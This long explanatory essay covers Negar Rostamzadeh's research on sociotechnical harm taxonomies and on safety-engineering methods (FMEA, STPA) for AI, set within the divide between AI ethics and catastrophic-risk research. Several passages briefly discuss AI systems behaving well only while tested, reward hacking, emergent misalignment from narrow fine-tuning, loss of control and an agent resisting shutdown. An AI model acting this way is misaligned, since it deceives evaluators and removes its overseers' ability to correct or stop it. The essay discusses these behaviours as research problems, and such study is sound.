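# Negar Rostamzadeh on harm taxonomies and catastrophic-risk framings of AI safety

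## What is the dispute over "AI safety", and where does Negar Rostamzadeh come into it?

Negar Rostamzadeh is a computer scientist at Google Research in Montreal. She has co-written a taxonomy of the harms that algorithmic systems cause and several studies that apply safety engineering to machine learning. Safety engineering, long established in fields such as aviation and medical devices, is the practice of finding and controlling dangers during design and operation. These papers use "safety" in one of its two current senses in AI research. The two senses are associated with different communities, worries and, to some extent, politics.

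AI safety can mean preventing powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe, either because the systems pursue aims nobody intended or because people misuse them. It can also mean preventing harm to people affected by AI systems already in use. Those who use the term in this second sense would call a credit model unsafe if it wrongly turned down applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, even if the bank had full control of the model and could switch it off. An AI agent that had learned to behave well only while being tested would alarm people concerned with catastrophe, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

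### The basic terms

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Either problem can exist without the other, though people often conflate them. A perfectly obedient model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a misaligned chatbot may do nothing worse than flatter its users.

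The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts produced for a group of governments in February 2026, puts help with weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Loss of control here means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Using evidence from before December 2025, the experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The report also covers jobs, fraud, non-consensual intimate imagery and loneliness among users of companion apps, so even the official use of "AI safety" is wider than catastrophe. Its stated focus, however, is risks at the frontier of AI capability, as a complement to other work on AI's broader social impacts.

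The central term on the other side is sociotechnical harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a taxonomy that Rostamzadeh co-wrote, defines harms from algorithmic systems as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". It adds that such harms arise through the interplay of technical components and power in society. On this definition, harm is what a person undergoes, and a defect in a model is at most part of its cause. This implies, though the paper does not put it this way, that a dangerous model sitting unused on a server has not yet done any sociotechnical harm, even though someone worried about catastrophe may be worried about exactly such a model.

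### The ethics–safety divide

The ethics–safety divide is the split between researchers who focus on present social harms of AI and those who focus on alignment and catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fears about superhuman AI later became a technical agenda that includes problems such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in the score it is trained to maximise. They trace the ethics side, which works on fairness, accountability and transparency, to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

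Safety researchers also tend to explain failure by looking for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a system of people and software that has absorbed old inequalities and now spreads them. Both groups use the word "alignment", but Roytburg and Miller argue that safety researchers treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice, where the question is whose values the system serves.

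The best-known statement from the catastrophic-risk side is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the signatories held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shelby and colleagues provide a fair counterpart from the ethics side: "Without intentionally designing for equity, algorithmic systems reinforce and amplify social inequalities."

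The two sentences don't contradict each other. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to address, and asked governments and industry to confront threats to human existence as well. The dispute is mostly over which risks deserve money, talent and lawmakers' attention. Some on the catastrophic-risk side have since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, as Axios reported in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025).

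Two recent studies have tried to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted the authors by the vocabulary of their papers, and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a single camp. The split is less clear than this, though, because 51% of the authors in their network had used terms from both vocabularies.

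In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked instead at how papers treat the other side's ideas. They had a language model score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how far each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Only 59 papers seriously tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other side outright.

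Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but they give their lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field, and a specialist can write such a paper without refusing anything. The number does show that papers normally don't mention the other field. So if a paper by Rostamzadeh on social harm leaves out extinction, it is doing what nearly all papers in its field do.

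### From video to responsible AI

Rostamzadeh did not start out in either camp. According to an older version of her staff page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, she completed a doctorate on video understanding at the University of Trento in 2017 and spent two years at Mila working on attention mechanisms, generative models and video captioning. She then worked on learning from limited data at the company Element AI. By the time of that profile, she was on Google's Responsible AI team, working mainly on the social implications of machine learning and on building fair systems.

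Art seems to have been part of her route into ethics research. In 2018 she co-founded a workshop series on computer vision for fashion, art and design, and in 2021 a companion series on the ethics of creative applications. The publication list on Google Research's *Negar Rostamzadeh* page shows that her work then spread to healthcare. It includes a documentation form for healthcare datasets and a method for finding answers by a medical language model that could worsen health inequalities. For another study, on fairness in African healthcare, researchers surveyed 625 members of the public in five countries and consulted 28 experts. All of this work clearly belongs to the ethics side of the divide.

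Rostamzadeh is now a staff research scientist at Google. She is also an adjunct professor of computer science at McGill University and belongs to Mila as one of its core industry members. Mila's current *Negar Rostamzadeh* page lists her focus as data attribution in large multimodal models, which means working out how particular training data shaped what a model learned and how it behaves. The societal implications of AI are no longer her main focus but remain "a substantial part" of her work.

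### What the "AI Alignment" label means

Mila's current *Negar Rostamzadeh* page also lists "AI Alignment" as one of four research topics, beside computer vision, generative models and multimodal learning. This deserves little weight, because the biography below it does not use the word and the French version of the page lists only the other three topics. It is also unclear which of the two meanings of alignment the tag refers to.

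Rostamzadeh's publications offer better evidence. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), on which Rostamzadeh is third of four authors, studies emergent misalignment, a central problem in alignment research. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, can make it misbehave on quite different subjects. The team wanted to locate the change inside the model.

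Kassem and colleagues started with the crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of internal features for two models so that researchers can compare the model before and after the extra training. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because their training mostly rewards reconstructing features that both models use all the time. The team added a term to the training objective that rewards accounting for the difference between the two models, and reserved most of the dictionary for features that the models do not share. They tested the method on ten models, each altered to have a known quirk. It found features that controlled the altered behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder tested. Adding the main misalignment feature to an unaltered model made it misbehave, and removing the feature from an altered model reduced the misbehaviour, though the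 effect was weaker.

These models were small, with one to nine billion parameters. The paper's impact statement presents the method as an aid to auditing and debugging deployed systems and does not mention extinction or loss of control. The acknowledgements include awards from Google and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of catastrophic-risk research, but do not tie either award to a particular author. So Rostamzadeh has worked on a technical problem that alignment researchers care about. This does not show that she shares their reasons, since people can want to know why a model started giving dangerous medical advice without holding any view on superintelligence.

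### Four joint papers

Rostamzadeh's connection to the dispute over the meaning of safety comes mainly from four earlier co-authored papers. Their lead authors are Renee Shelby, a researcher at Google, and Shalaleh Rismani of McGill.

- The harm taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks. Rostamzadeh is fifth of eleven authors.
- For the practitioner interviews, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people at six companies how they manage social and ethical risks, and what they made of two safety-engineering methods. Rostamzadeh is last of seven.
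- In the text-to-image study, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried those two methods on software that makes pictures from written prompts, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators. Rostamzadeh is last of six, and a footnote gives her joint senior authorship with AJung Moon of McGill.
- For the study of measures, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, gathered 791 ways of testing whether an AI system lives up to ethical principles, and asked which harms they could detect. Rostamzadeh is fourth of five.

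Shelby, Rismani, Moon and Rostamzadeh appear on all four papers, which suggests a sustained programme by a small group. Rostamzadeh is listed last on the interview study and the text-to-image study. Computing papers often give that place to a senior researcher who guided the work, so these are probably the two whose direction Rostamzadeh influenced most. This is an inference from custom, and only the text-to-image study explains its author order.

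The idea that brings these papers into the dispute is clearest in the study of measures, where Rismani and colleagues adopt a view from system safety engineering. On this view, safety is an emergent property, which means that it comes from the interaction of technical, human and organisational parts and can't be determined by examining any one of them. People may get hurt even when every component works as intended. If that is right, testing a model on its own leaves out much of what matters, whether the tester is looking for bias or for deception. This claim is about where to look for danger and does not by itself settle how large the danger could be.

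### No direct statement on catastrophe

Rostamzadeh appears to have made no public statement on extinction, loss of human control or a pause in AI development. Searches for interviews, talks, posts and signatures found none, and neither Mila's nor Google's profile mentions these topics. The current Mila page mentions keynotes and invited talks at several large conferences but doesn't give their titles.

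This is weak evidence about what she thinks. Press reports of open letters name the famous signatories (Axios mentions Susan Rice and will.i.am), so a research scientist's signature could easily go unreported. Many researchers also have opinions on the subject that they have never published.

Her position therefore has to be inferred from the joint papers, which are limited evidence of her own views. According to the methods sections, the lead author, Rismani, did much of the hands-on work, conducting all 30 of the practitioner interviews and leading the safety analysis in the text-to-image study. Three co-authors commented on that analysis, but the paper does not identify them. It is reasonable to suppose that Rostamzadeh accepts the main argument of a paper she signed, especially where she was a senior author. It is much less safe to treat a sentence from an eleven-author taxonomy as her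 own view, or the absence of a sentence about extinction as her decision.

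## What does the harm taxonomy include, and where does catastrophe fit?

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues set out to learn how computing researchers think about harm. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), the published version of their taxonomy, classifies the harms that researchers had written about by the middle of 2022. It contains no estimate of how likely any harm is.

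### How the team built it

The team carried out a scoping review, a literature survey meant to map a broad field rather than answer a narrow question. They searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, for eight phrases: "AI harm", "ML harm", "data harm", "algorithmic harm", "sociotechnical harm", "representational harm", "allocative harm" and "harm(s) taxonomy". They found 118 papers, or 85 after removing duplicates.

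The team found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the output of campaign groups and professional bodies. They then dropped 38 that were off topic or unavailable in full, which left 172 articles and frameworks. The search ran from February to July 2022, ending ten months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

Two researchers read every source and independently noted how it defined or framed harm. Each new kind of harm got its own label. The team merged labels that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and sorted the rest into groups. If one term dominated a group, it became the group's name. They did this sorting three times.

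Between April and September 2022, four of the authors also reviewed drafts with outsiders and revised the wording in response. The outsiders were product and program managers, fairness engineers, product policy researchers, and a mixed group of ethicists and social scientists. The authors found all of them through their own networks, and none of the four groups consisted of alignment researchers.

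Shelby and colleagues found strong agreement in the literature on three of the five final categories, which were representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. Some of this agreement is probably a product of the search, because "representational harm" and "allocative harm" were among the eight search phrases and would turn up work that already used those terms.

The team created the other two categories, interpersonal and societal harms, while sorting. These are much looser and contain 134 of the 169 codes counted in the paper across the five categories. Most of what resembles a catastrophe would also have to go in them.

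### The five categories

**Representational harms** occur when a system portrays or classifies people in ways that reinforce an unjust ranking of social groups. Shelby and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that online searches for first names associated with Black people returned a greater share of ads containing the word "arrest" than searches for first names associated with white people. Such ads could damage a person's reputation even if nobody refused them a job or a loan.

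**Allocative harms** occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or money from groups that society has long marginalized. For instance, when advertisers use a platform's targeting tools to hide housing ads from people of a particular race, those people have fewer homes to choose from.

**Quality-of-service harms** arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others. In a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, speech recognition made roughly 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The result is too old to be a good guide to current products, but it illustrates the category well. In another study, Black users described changing how they spoke so that the software would understand them, which is extra work that other customers did not have to do.

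**Interpersonal harms** cover damage to relations between people and to a person's sense of control over their own life. The paper quotes an account of a woman who leaves a controlling partner, who then begins to appear wherever she goes. One day her car's air conditioning turns off while she is driving. She calls the car company's customer support and discovers that a second person is using the car's app, which may have been working as designed.

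**Societal harms** are large in scale, usually indirect, and often the result of many small effects rather than a single incident. Bots that spread propaganda can create a false impression of mass agreement, even though each post has little effect. Shelby and colleagues describe these harms as damage to the emergent properties of social systems, and cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the concept.

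A single product can cause all five. Suppose that an employer buys software that screens job applicants using their CVs and recorded video answers.

| Category | Sub-types | What the hiring tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed | Guess applicants' gender from their faces and record a non-binary applicant as a man |
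| Allocative | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Rank men's CVs above equally good ones from women |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | Mishear applicants with certain accents, who then have to record their answers again |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violation | Infer that an applicant is pregnant and pass this on without her knowledge |
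| Societal | Information, cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic, and environmental harms | Shut the same people out of a whole industry, because most employers in it use the tool |

The tool is invented, but the paper discusses real research on several of these problems, including recommendation systems that favour men's CVs and poor speech recognition in job application videos. One harm can also cause another. Garbling an applicant's answers is a quality-of-service harm, and if the garbled transcript lowers the applicant's score, that is also an allocative harm. The societal harm would be the hardest to detect, since an audit of any one employer could miss it.

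Shelby and colleagues expect such overlaps and advise users to look for several harms at once. The later study of measures also uses their categories.

### Where a catastrophe would go

The taxonomy already includes some of the harms people worry about from powerful AI. Political and civic harms include the use of algorithmic systems as weapons of war, the erosion of democracy and the loss of human rights. Macro socio-economic harms include "flash crashes", in which automated financial systems fail suddenly and on a large scale, and unemployment caused by technology. Physical injury, for example from collisions, comes under diminished health and well-being.

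Most of these get only a few words, however, and some are grouped oddly. One sub-type includes both weapons of war and mistakes in court transcripts.

This happens because the taxonomy sorts harms by kind, not by severity or the number of people affected. Catastrophic risk is defined mostly by its scale, so it would have no obvious place in a taxonomy designed this way, however much attention the team gave it. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon that killed a million people, the taxonomy, read literally, would classify the deaths as diminished health and well-being, a sub-type of interpersonal harm. The same sub-type includes the distress of a woman whose app kept sending her updates about a pregnancy that had ended in miscarriage.

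Loss of human control over AI is a more serious gap, because it differs from the harms in the taxonomy in kind as well as in size. The taxonomy includes the terms "loss of agency or control" and "existential harm", but neither covers extinction or AI systems that nobody can stop. "Loss of agency or control" is a sub-type about the autonomy of individuals. Its examples include profiling that decides who can get basic services, and a photo app that showed someone a picture of their dead mother during a working day. "Existential harm" refers to people being "portrayed in overly reductive terms".

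The main text of the paper has no category for human extinction or for loss of human control over AI. One could stretch "loss of agency" to cover an AI takeover, since everyone would lose a great deal of agency, but this would only describe what the victims had suffered and would not help anyone see the takeover coming.

Shelby and colleagues' references include some work from the catastrophic-risk side of the field, such as a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on malicious uses of AI and a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. They cite the 2019 article only for financial harm and unemployment, which are near-term concerns.

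### Why the gap is not evidence against the risk

All eight search phrases contain the word "harm". Alignment researchers tend to write about risk, misalignment, control or reward hacking, so the search would miss much of their work. Following citations from the first 85 papers would probably not have helped much. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in the two fields mostly co-author papers within their own field, so the citations may rarely have led from one field to the other.

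Defining harm as lived experience narrows the taxonomy's scope further, since nobody has lived through the loss of human control over AI, though many researchers have described such an event in advance. The taxonomy does include some harms that researchers had only predicted, but the definition still favours harms with identifiable victims. The team also deliberately gave priority to descriptions from marginalised communities.

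A review designed this way would very likely have left out extinction whether the risk was negligible or enormous, so the omission is not evidence against the risk. This is an inference from the method, and Shelby and colleagues draw no conclusions about catastrophe from the omission. They asked how computing researchers conceptualise harm, and such a survey cannot show how likely a future event is.

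The omission could still cause problems in practice. The team designed the taxonomy mainly for practitioners with minimal knowledge of harms, who are also the most likely to mistake it for a complete list. The missing categories hardly matter for a practitioner working on speech recognition, but one working on autonomous agents would find nothing in the list to prompt them to ask whether anyone could stop an agent that had begun to resist being shut down.

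### The limits of a list

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge most of the taxonomy's weaknesses. Their sources are mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook, which affects whose experiences count as harm. The focus on scholarly work also leaves out community campaigns about algorithmic systems. Shelby and colleagues also consider "harm" an incomplete lens because it can miss lesser problems, such as the inconvenience that arises when people exercise a right to have their data deleted.

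They also decline to give normative guidance on how to identify, evaluate or control harms, and warn against using the list on its own to quantify how harmful a system is overall. The warning seems right, because the twenty sub-types are so unequal that a count of them would be close to meaningless. A search engine that stereotypes, demeans and erases several groups would score higher than a weapon whose only harm is killing people.

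Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) report in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define it. Shelby and colleagues worked around such gaps by recording either a definition or a looser framing from each source. This was sensible, but it makes the categories look tidier than the research they are based on. Choosing names partly by how often people cite them also favours ideas that are already popular.

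The most important limit for the question of catastrophe is that a taxonomy can hinder people's imagination by drawing attention away from harms it doesn't list. Shelby and colleagues call this a paradox, because a taxonomy also makes people more systematic and less dependent on what those in the room happen to think of. They ask users to "retain their critical imagination in considering novel harms".

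Someone worried about catastrophe could fairly reply that this is not enough, because a list drawn from past research cannot cover unprecedented events.

The taxonomy withstands this objection better than one might expect, because new technologies often hurt people in familiar ways. Shelby and colleagues note that little research existed on the harms of text-to-image models when they wrote, but their paper already mentions non-consensual sexual imagery made with generative AI and the threat that image generators pose to creative work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* now includes non-consensual intimate imagery among its risks, so a product team that used the taxonomy in 2023 would have had warning of this risk.

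But abusers were sharing sexual images without consent, and companies were profiting from artists' ideas, long before image generators existed. Loss of control over AI has no comparable history for researchers to document, so the objection seems correct here. Shelby and colleagues partly accept it, calling the task of anticipating harms from novel systems "especially challenging" and offering earlier research only as a starting point. Telling practitioners to use their imagination is good advice, but it gives them no procedure for finding a danger that nobody has yet described.

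The paper suggests studying how known harms depend on one another, and cites Roel Dobbe's work on system safety. In principle, someone who traces how one failure leads to the next could find an outcome that is on no list, if they follow the chain far enough and include the right parts of the system.

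## How do the safety-engineering studies trace harm to the whole system?

Rostamzadeh's other three joint papers take the opposite approach to the taxonomy. They start with the people and software that make up a system and identify what could go wrong between them.

### Safety as an emergent property

Engineers used to explain most accidents as chains of failures, such as a part breaking or a person making a mistake. On that view, making the parts more reliable prevents accidents. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes how this approach came to look inadequate as systems grew more complex and began to depend on software. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as an emergent property of the whole system instead.

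*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that a system can be reliable without being safe. Suppose engineers remove every measurable bias from a model that predicts crime. Officers may still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests become new training data and the bias returns, even though the model worked as its designers intended.

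Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. Designers often can't control those conditions, but they can try to keep the system out of that state.

Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart, who both worked on the interview study, have since restated the case with two other researchers in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). According to the paper, good test scores for bias, robustness or alignment are properties of a component, and are necessary but do not establish that a system is safe. One of its examples is Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well on a military tanker. The system on the airliner differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by treating a model's test scores as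 proof that every product built on the model was safe.

### How FMEA works

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s and belongs to the older, part-by-part tradition. An analyst goes through six steps:

1. List everything the system has to do, or every step in a process.
2. For each item, list the ways it could fail. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
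4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. List the checks that might catch the failure and score how hard it is to detect, from 1 (easy) to 10 (very hard).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Multiplying the scores can rank a catastrophic failure below a less severe one. In an invented example, a medical chatbot has one failure that would kill many patients, almost never happens and is nearly impossible to detect, so it scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. Another failure, muddling appointment dates, does moderate damage, happens often and is fairly easy to spot. It scores 5 × 7 × 4 = 140, so a team that followed the ranking would fix it first.

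Something similar happened in the text-to-image study, for which Rismani and colleagues published some of their scores. A complete failure to filter sensitive data out of the training set scored 80 (10 × 4 × 2). Removing too much harmless data scored 112 (8 × 7 × 2), although it would only make the dataset too small. But a filter that caught only some of the sensitive data scored 315, largely because this was more likely and harder to notice than a complete failure, and it seems sensible to rank that problem highest.

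The severity scale also stops at 10, so an analyst who gives a 10 to a failure that kills one person cannot score a failure that kills a million any higher. A careful team could override the ranking, but they would then be relying on their own judgement rather than the arithmetic.

### How STPA works

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, treats safety as an emergent property. Rismani and colleagues introduce it with the example of a company repairing a roof. The analyst first names the losses that matter, such as the death of a worker, and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as people working near a steep, bare edge. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the company can control, since it can put up fences on this roof but not on the neighbour's.

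The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. In the example, a foreman tells the roofers when to start, and a scaffolder tells the foreman when the fence is ready. The analyst then considers whether each instruction could be dangerous if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. Sending the roofers up before the fence is ready is an unsafe control action.

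Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. For example, the scaffolder's message about a delay might have gone to the wrong phone, so the foreman thought the fence was up. No tool broke, and the foreman acted sensibly on the information available. The remedy is a new rule, such as requiring the foreman to see the fence before anyone goes up.

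STPA does not score likelihood, so a rare disaster cannot drop down the list because of a low score. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often multiply together low failure rates for individual parts and then ignore the risk. For a new technology, there may be no trustworthy failure rates. However, STPA gives a team a long list of problems without showing which to fix first, and no team has time to fix everything.

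STPA also shares part of the weakness of a harm taxonomy. It can reveal causes that nobody has written down, but analysts still have to name the losses at the start. If they leave out loss of human control over AI, they are unlikely to find it in the later steps. Some researchers now include it, as in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

### What practitioners made of the methods

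The interview study ran between June and August 2022. Of the 30 participants, 11 were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, so their answers are first impressions of the methods.

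Most participants wanted more structure. They had no agreed definition of social and ethical risk, and they combined reading, brainstorming and tests that one engineer described as "bespoke for every project". Rismani and colleagues report strong agreement that both methods would offer useful structure. Many liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they stand to lose. They thought FMEA would need a separate study of the social setting, because its steps do not include examining how people and the software interact.

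They were much less sure that their employers would use either method. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and one ethics analyst said that risk work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". A product manager thought that companies would have to hire a new type of person and dramatically change their incentives.

Participants also doubted that the methods would suit general-purpose models, which have many uses or no defined use. An analyst can list what a tyre has to do, but people might use the same language model to write poetry and to get medical advice. One research scientist said that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries, which makes them hard to list for an FMEA. Another said that people often can't tell whether a social risk is 10% or 90% likely, in which case the occurrence score is little more than a guess. The objection about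 general-purpose models has become more serious since 2022, because so many products now depend on them.

Rismani and colleagues accept that such models need further investigation and that neither method can be used to answer the question "is this a good technology for society?" Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Using FMEA or STPA might make it marginally safer, but could not address the objection that nobody should automate this task. The same limit would apply to deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all.

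### The text-to-image study

The team then tried both methods on text-to-image software, using what the 15 artists and the eight developers and evaluators had told them. The analysis was a proof of concept, and the artists and developers did not take part in it. Each method took the lead author roughly 10 to 12 hours to apply. Four of the six authors had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience of safety engineering.

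They looked at three stages in the life of a product.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | One of the problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text removes new English words |
| Combining the image model with other models | 14 | 16 | A prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 | A client gives a filmmaker the requirements late |

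For the data stage, the team used the published description of how Google prepared data for its Parti image model. A series of filters removed material such as sensitive data, adult content, non-English text and captions that didn't match their pictures. The team considered how each filter could remove too little, remove too much or do something unintended. Of the 22 failure modes, 12 had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten concerned matters such as image quality.

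The team had not seen the failure involving new English words discussed elsewhere. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a filter that doesn't recognise them could leave artists from those groups with a tool that can't draw what they describe. Few people would think to look for discrimination in a language filter, so finding this failure is a good result for a method that goes through a process one step at a time.

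The STPA of the same stage shows more clearly how to trace harm to the whole system. The team named six possible losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then identified three hazards: a training dataset with poor-quality text-image pairs, one with harmful content, and one with too little diversity. In their diagram, a responsible-AI team decides what the filters should remove, a product team builds and adjusts the filters, and software does the filtering.

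In one of the 22 unsafe control actions, the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late. The product team then has no time to build the right filters and may train the model on data that should have been filtered out. Rismani and colleagues link this delay to all three hazards. Testing the finished model might catch some of the harmful pictures but would not reveal that the requirements had arrived late, so the company could patch the model and make the same mistake with the next one.

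The FMEA partly covered this area, since one of its entries lists a missing filtering requirement as the cause of a failure. But only the STPA identified problems in how the two teams dealt with each other, and so pointed to someone who could fix them.

At the second stage, the researchers examined a product with one model that screens prompts, one that generates images and one that filters the images. They found that a feedback loop might be missing. If the responsible-AI team designs the image filter and the product team never sees what it blocks, the product team may keep adjusting the image model without knowing what that model gets wrong.

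The third stage, in which a filmmaker uses the product to plan a video for a client, is less convincing. Some of its unsafe control actions are serious, such as making a video that spreads misinformation. Others, such as writing prompts that produce dull pictures or giving up after a few attempts, are hard to call safety problems. They appear because the team counted creativity and efficiency among the possible losses, and STPA treats every listed loss the same way.

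The study shows that the two methods can produce many plausible problems without detailed knowledge of the model. It does not show that they find more problems than other methods, because the team did not compare them with the same number of hours of brainstorming without them. The team checked its findings against published research, and several matched known problems, including non-consensual sexual imagery. It acknowledges that full validation is hard when the failures have not happened yet, and that wrong assumptions about the system would make the analysis wrong.

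They also left out the image model's architecture because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a set of controls. This is a significant omission for anyone mainly worried about what goes on inside a model.

In the later *From Silos to Systems*, which Rostamzadeh did not co-author, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and text-to-image software. They found that the main steps carried over but needed changes to handle opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs. This partly answers the practitioners' doubts, although two of the three systems had a single, well-defined medical use.

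### What existing tests measure

If safety depends on the whole system, tests of AI should cover the whole system. In *Measuring What Matters* (October 2025), Rismani and colleagues tried to find out whether the tests do, drawing on 791 measures from 257 papers on principles such as fairness and privacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study.

Rismani and colleagues link each measure to harm through a chain that runs from component to attribute, measure, hazard and harm. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The component is the model's output, and the attribute is how approvals are distributed between groups. The measure might be a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of the most advantaged group. If those rates are 42% and 60% (invented figures), the ratio is 0.7. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8, so the result signals the hazard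 that the system distributes loans unequally. The harm occurs when someone who should have had a loan does not get one.

A measure is of little use unless people know which hazard it indicates and what results should concern them. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set the threshold.

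The tests also concentrated on a few parts of the system. Of the 791 measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between users and the output, and 16.2% the input data. These categories overlap. The authors give no overall figure for measures of the full system, but such measures made up 10.7% of the 205 linked to societal harms. That is about 22 measures, or just under 3% of the whole collection, and none of the other reported figures suggests many more.

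Even this small number overstates how many measures could trace harm through the whole system, because fifteen of the full-system measures concerned sustainability, such as a system's total energy use. Adding up energy use is useful, but, as the authors acknowledge, it doesn't show how one part of a system might cause another to do something dangerous.

The study adopts Leveson and Dobbe's claim that harm can emerge even when each component works as intended, as when a model performs very well in tests but its users come to rely on it too much. It does not test this claim, but it shows that if the claim is right, most published measures are poorly suited to detecting such harm. The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that a user later experienced.

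The measures covered all five categories in the harm taxonomy but left large gaps within them. Every measure linked to societal harm concerned either information (including whether people could understand the system) or the environment. None concerned political, cultural or socio-economic harm, so the collection can't be used to test for the erosion of democracy or mass unemployment. None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, even though many of these harms build up slowly.

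The results depend partly on the researchers' judgement, since they had to decide which hazard and harm each measure signalled. Two of them independently coded the first 100 measures and then agreed on an approach, and the lead author coded most of the rest. The team has released the full collection, so other researchers can check these decisions. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection in detail.

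The age of the material is a bigger limitation. The database search covered papers published up to August 2023, and the team accepted only peer-reviewed work, which excludes much research on new models. The review also focused on systems built for particular applications. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how developers test general-purpose models and autonomous agents today.

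## Does this work conflict with alignment and catastrophic-risk research?

Rostamzadeh's work conflicts with alignment and catastrophic-risk research less than the divide between AI ethics and AI safety would suggest. The two sides could disagree about which harms matter most, where harm comes from, or which methods count as safety work. In their joint papers, Rostamzadeh and her co-authors take a clear position only on where harm comes from, and most alignment researchers could accept much of that position.

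### Which harms matter most

The harm taxonomy does not rank harms, so it cannot show whether biased hiring software matters more or less than losing control of AI. Claims that one matters more come from commentators, for example in two articles that Rostamzadeh did not write. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*. Roytburg and Miller cite the other article, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", whose title refers to a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk.

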